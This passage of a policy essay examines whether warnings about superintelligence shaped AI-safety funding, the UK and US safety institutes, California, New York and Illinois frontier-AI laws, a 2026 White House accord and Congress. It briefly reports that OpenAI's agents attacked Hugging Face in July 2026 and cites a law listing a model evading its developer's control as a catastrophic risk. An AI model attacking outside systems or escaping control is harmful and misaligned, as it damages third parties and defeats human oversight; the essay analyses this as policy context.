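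Joint papers are one way a company's interests can influence university research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found Google DeepMind staff on 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Together, these are at most about a tenth of the safety papers whose full text could be read, and about twice as many as credited Open Philanthropy. DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, so its staff often joined projects that others led. They may have suggested the subject or helped with one the academics had already chosen.

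Companies can also influence academics in ways that wouldn't show up in a count of joint papers. They decide who gets access to their models, and outsiders can't audit a model without it. Hooker said in 2023 that much of researchers' frustration was about how to audit these models and take part in building them. A doctoral student who hopes to work for Anthropic may also choose a subject that Anthropic cares about, even if she has had no contact with anyone there.

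Cole Donovan, who used to work on science policy at the White House, blames the promise of superintelligence rather than the fear of it. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (2025), he compares it with fusion energy, where he thinks easy promises draw money away from the hard engineering problems. He doesn't say how much money AI research has lost this way. But Anthropic's commitments to computing and infrastructure alone are several hundred times what all the safety donors expected to give in 2026. If even a small part of such sums would otherwise have paid for other research, the promise of superintelligence has diverted far more money than the warnings could have.

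The largest gap in the evidence is how much company money goes to academics who study safety, and what those academics worked on before they took it. Some of this information is already public, because researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. Someone could repeat the search that found Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, this time for company funding, and then compare what each recipient studied before and after their first company grant.

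## Whether the warnings have changed law and public spending since 2023

British ministers announced a taskforce on advanced AI in March 2023, shortly before the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. They promised it £100 million in April, five weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. They mentioned safety, but they also wanted Britain to lead in building and using the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Neither warning can have given them the idea of spending the money.

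The warnings changed what the money was for. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and the official account listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. In June he chose the investor Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times that April called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By November, when Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test the most advanced models for dangers. Ministers had left the work on British competitiveness to other officials.

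Safety researchers gained well-paid public jobs. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that the government exempted the institute from civil service pay limits. Its staff have included Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution. The AI companies got free expert testing and could decide how much access to give, because no law required them to give any. Still, the sum was small compared with the roughly £900 million that the same government promised that March for a supercomputer and other computing for AI research.

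In February 2025 the UK's new government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. For people who think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, this is a real example of a public body openly dropping one of their subjects. But it is weak evidence that fear of superintelligence caused the change, because ministers justified it by pointing to crime and national security.

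### The American institute

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had needed at the time. That week, his administration also announced an AI Safety Institute within the federal agency that sets technical standards.

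People close to the safety donors had some part in the executive order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". RAND is a large research institute that advises governments, and Matheny is a prominent figure in effective altruism. The head of a think tank has good reason to tell his staff that their work matters, so his remark doesn't show how much of the order came from RAND.

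Safety researchers did not get a windfall from the American government. Congress allowed the U.S. AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. About four decades earlier, DARPA had requested $50 million, not adjusted for inflation, for the first year of its Strategic Computing program.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had been voluntary. The centre still tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

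The AI companies don't seem to have wanted the institute weakened. In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits in asking Congress to make it permanent. They may have liked having a federal body that tested their models but couldn't stop them. But an election then undid much of what the warnings had achieved in Washington.

### What the states enacted

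California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on "frontier models". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three apply to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Biden's order, which is no longer in force, used the same threshold. The state laws impose more requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

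| Law | Signed | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | developers of frontier models, with more duties above $500m in revenue | makes them disclose safety practices and report serious incidents; protects whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, then amended | the same | much the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | the same | much the same, plus a yearly outside audit above $500m |
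| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | organisations that want the state to recognise them as AI verifiers | sets up a voluntary system for assessing AI |
| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | AI auditors | creates a public registry and bars unregistered auditors from 2029 |

The path from the warnings to California's SB 53 is fairly easy to follow. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to The Hill, that bill would have required companies to test models before release and held them responsible for harm. Its author, Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, a milder bill that he tailored to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025).

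Newsom had objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards based on a model's size without considering whether anyone used it in risky settings. He still signed SB 53, which also covers models based on how much computing went into them, probably because its lighter duties mattered more to him than that objection.

SB 53 addresses the fear of losing control of AI. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way this could happen. A legislator who had only heard about deepfakes and biased hiring software would have had no reason to include that. The threshold of 50 people is far below the harm described in the warnings, which were about the death of everyone.

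Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, according to Fortune (2025).

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, without the ban.

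Illinois then went further than either state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's yearly audit as a first in the United States. The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, with amendments that its supporters had negotiated with Anthropic and Senate Republicans, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Illinois Senate Passes SB 315*, a summary of local reporting. Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed this bill and trade groups opposed it.

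California's 2026 laws had a different sponsor. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, as the source of the bill. An earlier draft would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the commission does not appear in the final law's title. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework that survived "voluntary" and "flexible".

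### Whether the rules burden small rivals

These laws mostly don't impose rules that small AI companies can't afford. Critics who suspect regulatory capture predict that the big companies will use the warnings to get such rules. A start-up that adapts an existing model or trains a small one falls below the computing threshold and has no duties under these laws. A start-up that trains a very large model but has little revenue has some duties, but doesn't need the Illinois audit. SB 53 is also meant to help small developers by making cloud computing available to them.

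The audit is a fixed cost, so it could still give the largest firms an advantage over other large firms, but a company with revenue of $500 million is very unlikely to fail because of it.

The computing threshold may cause more trouble later because it is fixed while computing keeps getting cheaper. In a few years, many more developers could exceed it. SB 53 partly addresses this. The Governor of California (2025) says that a state department must recommend updates to the law every year, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

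A better version of the capture argument is that the companies use mild laws to keep out strict ones. The record from 2024 to 2025 fits this well. The leading companies fought SB 1047 or tried to soften it, and the next two states to act settled for disclosure requirements. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so SB 53 can't have required much new work from it. Gadget Review reports that the penalty in Illinois is $3 million, which is about 20 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

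That explanation fits 2026 less well. If OpenAI had accepted SB 53 to avoid stricter rules, it would presumably have resisted the next step. Instead it supported the Illinois audits, even though it had not endorsed California's weaker law the year before. It also supported both of California's September laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Gizmodo's headline called those two laws "AI Industry-Approved", but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared different rules in every state. OpenAI may have concluded that more rules were coming anyway and that it was better to help write them.

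Auditors are the group that most clearly profits. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire them every year, and from 2029 California will allow only auditors on its registry to audit compliance with state law. The registry is a small licensing system of the kind that Andreessen feared, except that it protects auditors rather than AI companies. It has a good purpose, since an audit is worthless if the auditor isn't independent. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the registered firms will have an interest in keeping the registry short and in more laws that require audits.

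### Before and after the July attack

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers, five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, so neither it nor the September warnings influenced the law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law's drafters modelled much of it on California's and New York's laws.

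California's two laws were also well under way by July. SB 813 passed its first Senate committee 10 to 0 in April 2025 and another in January 2026. The legislature finished its session at the end of August, days before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and only the governor's signature remained. When Newsom signed the bill, McNerney said that "just this week we learned" that the most powerful AI systems threaten humanity. He was using the alarm to explain a bill he had worked on for more than a year. Newsom might well have signed it without that alarm, since he had signed SB 53 in an earlier September, when there was much less of it.

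In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of almost 270 pages on governing frontier models in June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the bill included audits, incident reports and duties that depended on a developer's size. The attack may have won the bill some supporters, but it didn't prompt the bill, since the sponsors had already released their draft.

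After July, the incidents are much harder to separate from the warnings, because the incidents caused some of the warnings. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack in his September essay, and Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) puts it first among the events that led Trump to invite the executives to the White House. More than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and Amodei's essay followed before Trump's invitation. Because the attack had actually happened, it was also much harder to dismiss as marketing than a forecast of extinction.

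### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to ensure that problems get fixed, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

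Amodei had made three requests that month. The accord partly meets the first, for outside evaluators. IANS describes only independent audits or evaluations, which one visit a year would satisfy, so Townhall goes too far in saying that the companies agreed to embed evaluators in their laboratories. The accord doesn't meet the second request, for joint limits on the pace of progress. Trump vowed that week never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and had already said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

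On the third, talks with authoritarian governments, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed days earlier to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. IANS reports that the two countries had resumed official AI talks in May after a gap of about two years. September's warnings may be why the dialogue is about superintelligence, but they can't have restarted the talks.

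The executives got no waiver from competition law, so they gained very little if they were after a cartel. Townhall, which supports the accord, thinks it should end their "dubious petition" for a waiver. The executives did avoid binding rules, at least from this president. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

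A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed. If a small developer's model caused damage, the victims' lawyers could argue that the developer was careless because it had no safety committee on its board, unlike the six firms in the accord. Six of the richest companies in the world would then have helped set the standard for everyone else. This is a more plausible route to capture than the state laws, though no court is known to have used the accord this way.

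Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law, so it covers systems far less capable than those Bostrom wrote about. The order imposes no requirements on companies. It started a 60-day process for drafting a new legal definition, which would matter only if Congress adopted it.

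The warnings also drew opposition from the administration, which attacked effective altruism in September for promoting AI "doom". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about the risk. Whatever its merits, the accusation that people with something to gain are behind the warnings has become a political argument against acting on them.

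### The new Congress

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't separate fear of superintelligence from fear of higher electricity bills.

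Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting, which three states had required before the July attack made it easier to argue for, and make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. The disclosure and audit requirement looks more like an effect of the warnings than incident reporting does. A legislator could want hacking reported without fearing an intelligence explosion, but it is hard to see why one would single out self-improving AI without having heard the argument that I. J. Good first made.

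The bill has also moved closer to Amodei's request for a national minimum that states could exceed. But Democrats had their own reasons to protect state laws, many of which their party had passed. The reports also don't show that Anthropic asked Trahan for the change.

Trump could veto any binding law that Congress passes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. He thinks this would be hard at the present level of concern, unless the rules were so diluted that they did little. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has long urged people to work on AI risk and has received money from Open Philanthropy, so he has little reason to understate what the warnings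 could achieve.

He is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft and tightening chip export controls. People worried about superintelligence have long supported chip controls, but Lau and colleagues trace the immediate cause of November's push in Congress to a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. If Congress passes the controls, the people who gave the warnings will be pleased, but that won't show that their warnings brought the controls about.

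More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help Congress work out what happened when AI systems malfunction or someone compromises them. July's break-ins influenced this plan more than forecasts of extinction did.

### Fellows on Capitol Hill

Members of Congress have few staff of their own to advise them on AI. Irwin, in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (October 2026), found no House member who directly employed someone to work only on AI. Outside groups therefore lend them staff. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or for federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, runs the best-known such programme in AI.

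Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest, of $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't reveal who gave it. The Washington Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic offices where Horizon placed fellows. Horizon also placed fellows in the White House and the defence and commerce departments.

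Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules, which he called a conflict of interest. Horizon's main known donor, Open Philanthropy, is a foundation rather than an AI company, though The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that it was also an early backer of OpenAI. A more accurate complaint would be that a donor with strong views about AI is paying people who help write laws on it.

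Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs, and leaves the fellows' work entirely to the offices that host them. A source close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Even if all of this is true, the funding could still go disproportionately to people who worry about AI, because they are more likely to apply for a year's work on it.

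The Examiner's strongest example is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had a Horizon fellow in his office. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and Banks had his own reasons to propose it, since he was already attacking Nvidia over China. The Senate included the act in its defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version that December, so any influence the fellow had on Banks did not change the law. The same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang.

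Fellowships of this kind are older than the alarm about AI. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices over 11 years, and its founder modelled it on a health foundation's programme for medical professionals, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). That foundation also cares about the laws its fellows work on, but a member of Congress who doubts a doctor's advice can ask plenty of other doctors. On superintelligence, the member may have only the fellow and the lobbyists to consult. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent $26 million, so an office that gave up its fellow would probably hear more from the companies.

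Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likes the fellowships but asked Transformer why Congress relies on private money for experts "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress used to hire its own experts through the Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, which wrote some 750 reports for congressional committees. Its board had equal numbers from each party, but Republicans abolished the office in the 1990s to shrink the government. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, which runs its own AI fellowship for conservatives, estimates that a new version of the office would cost close to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.
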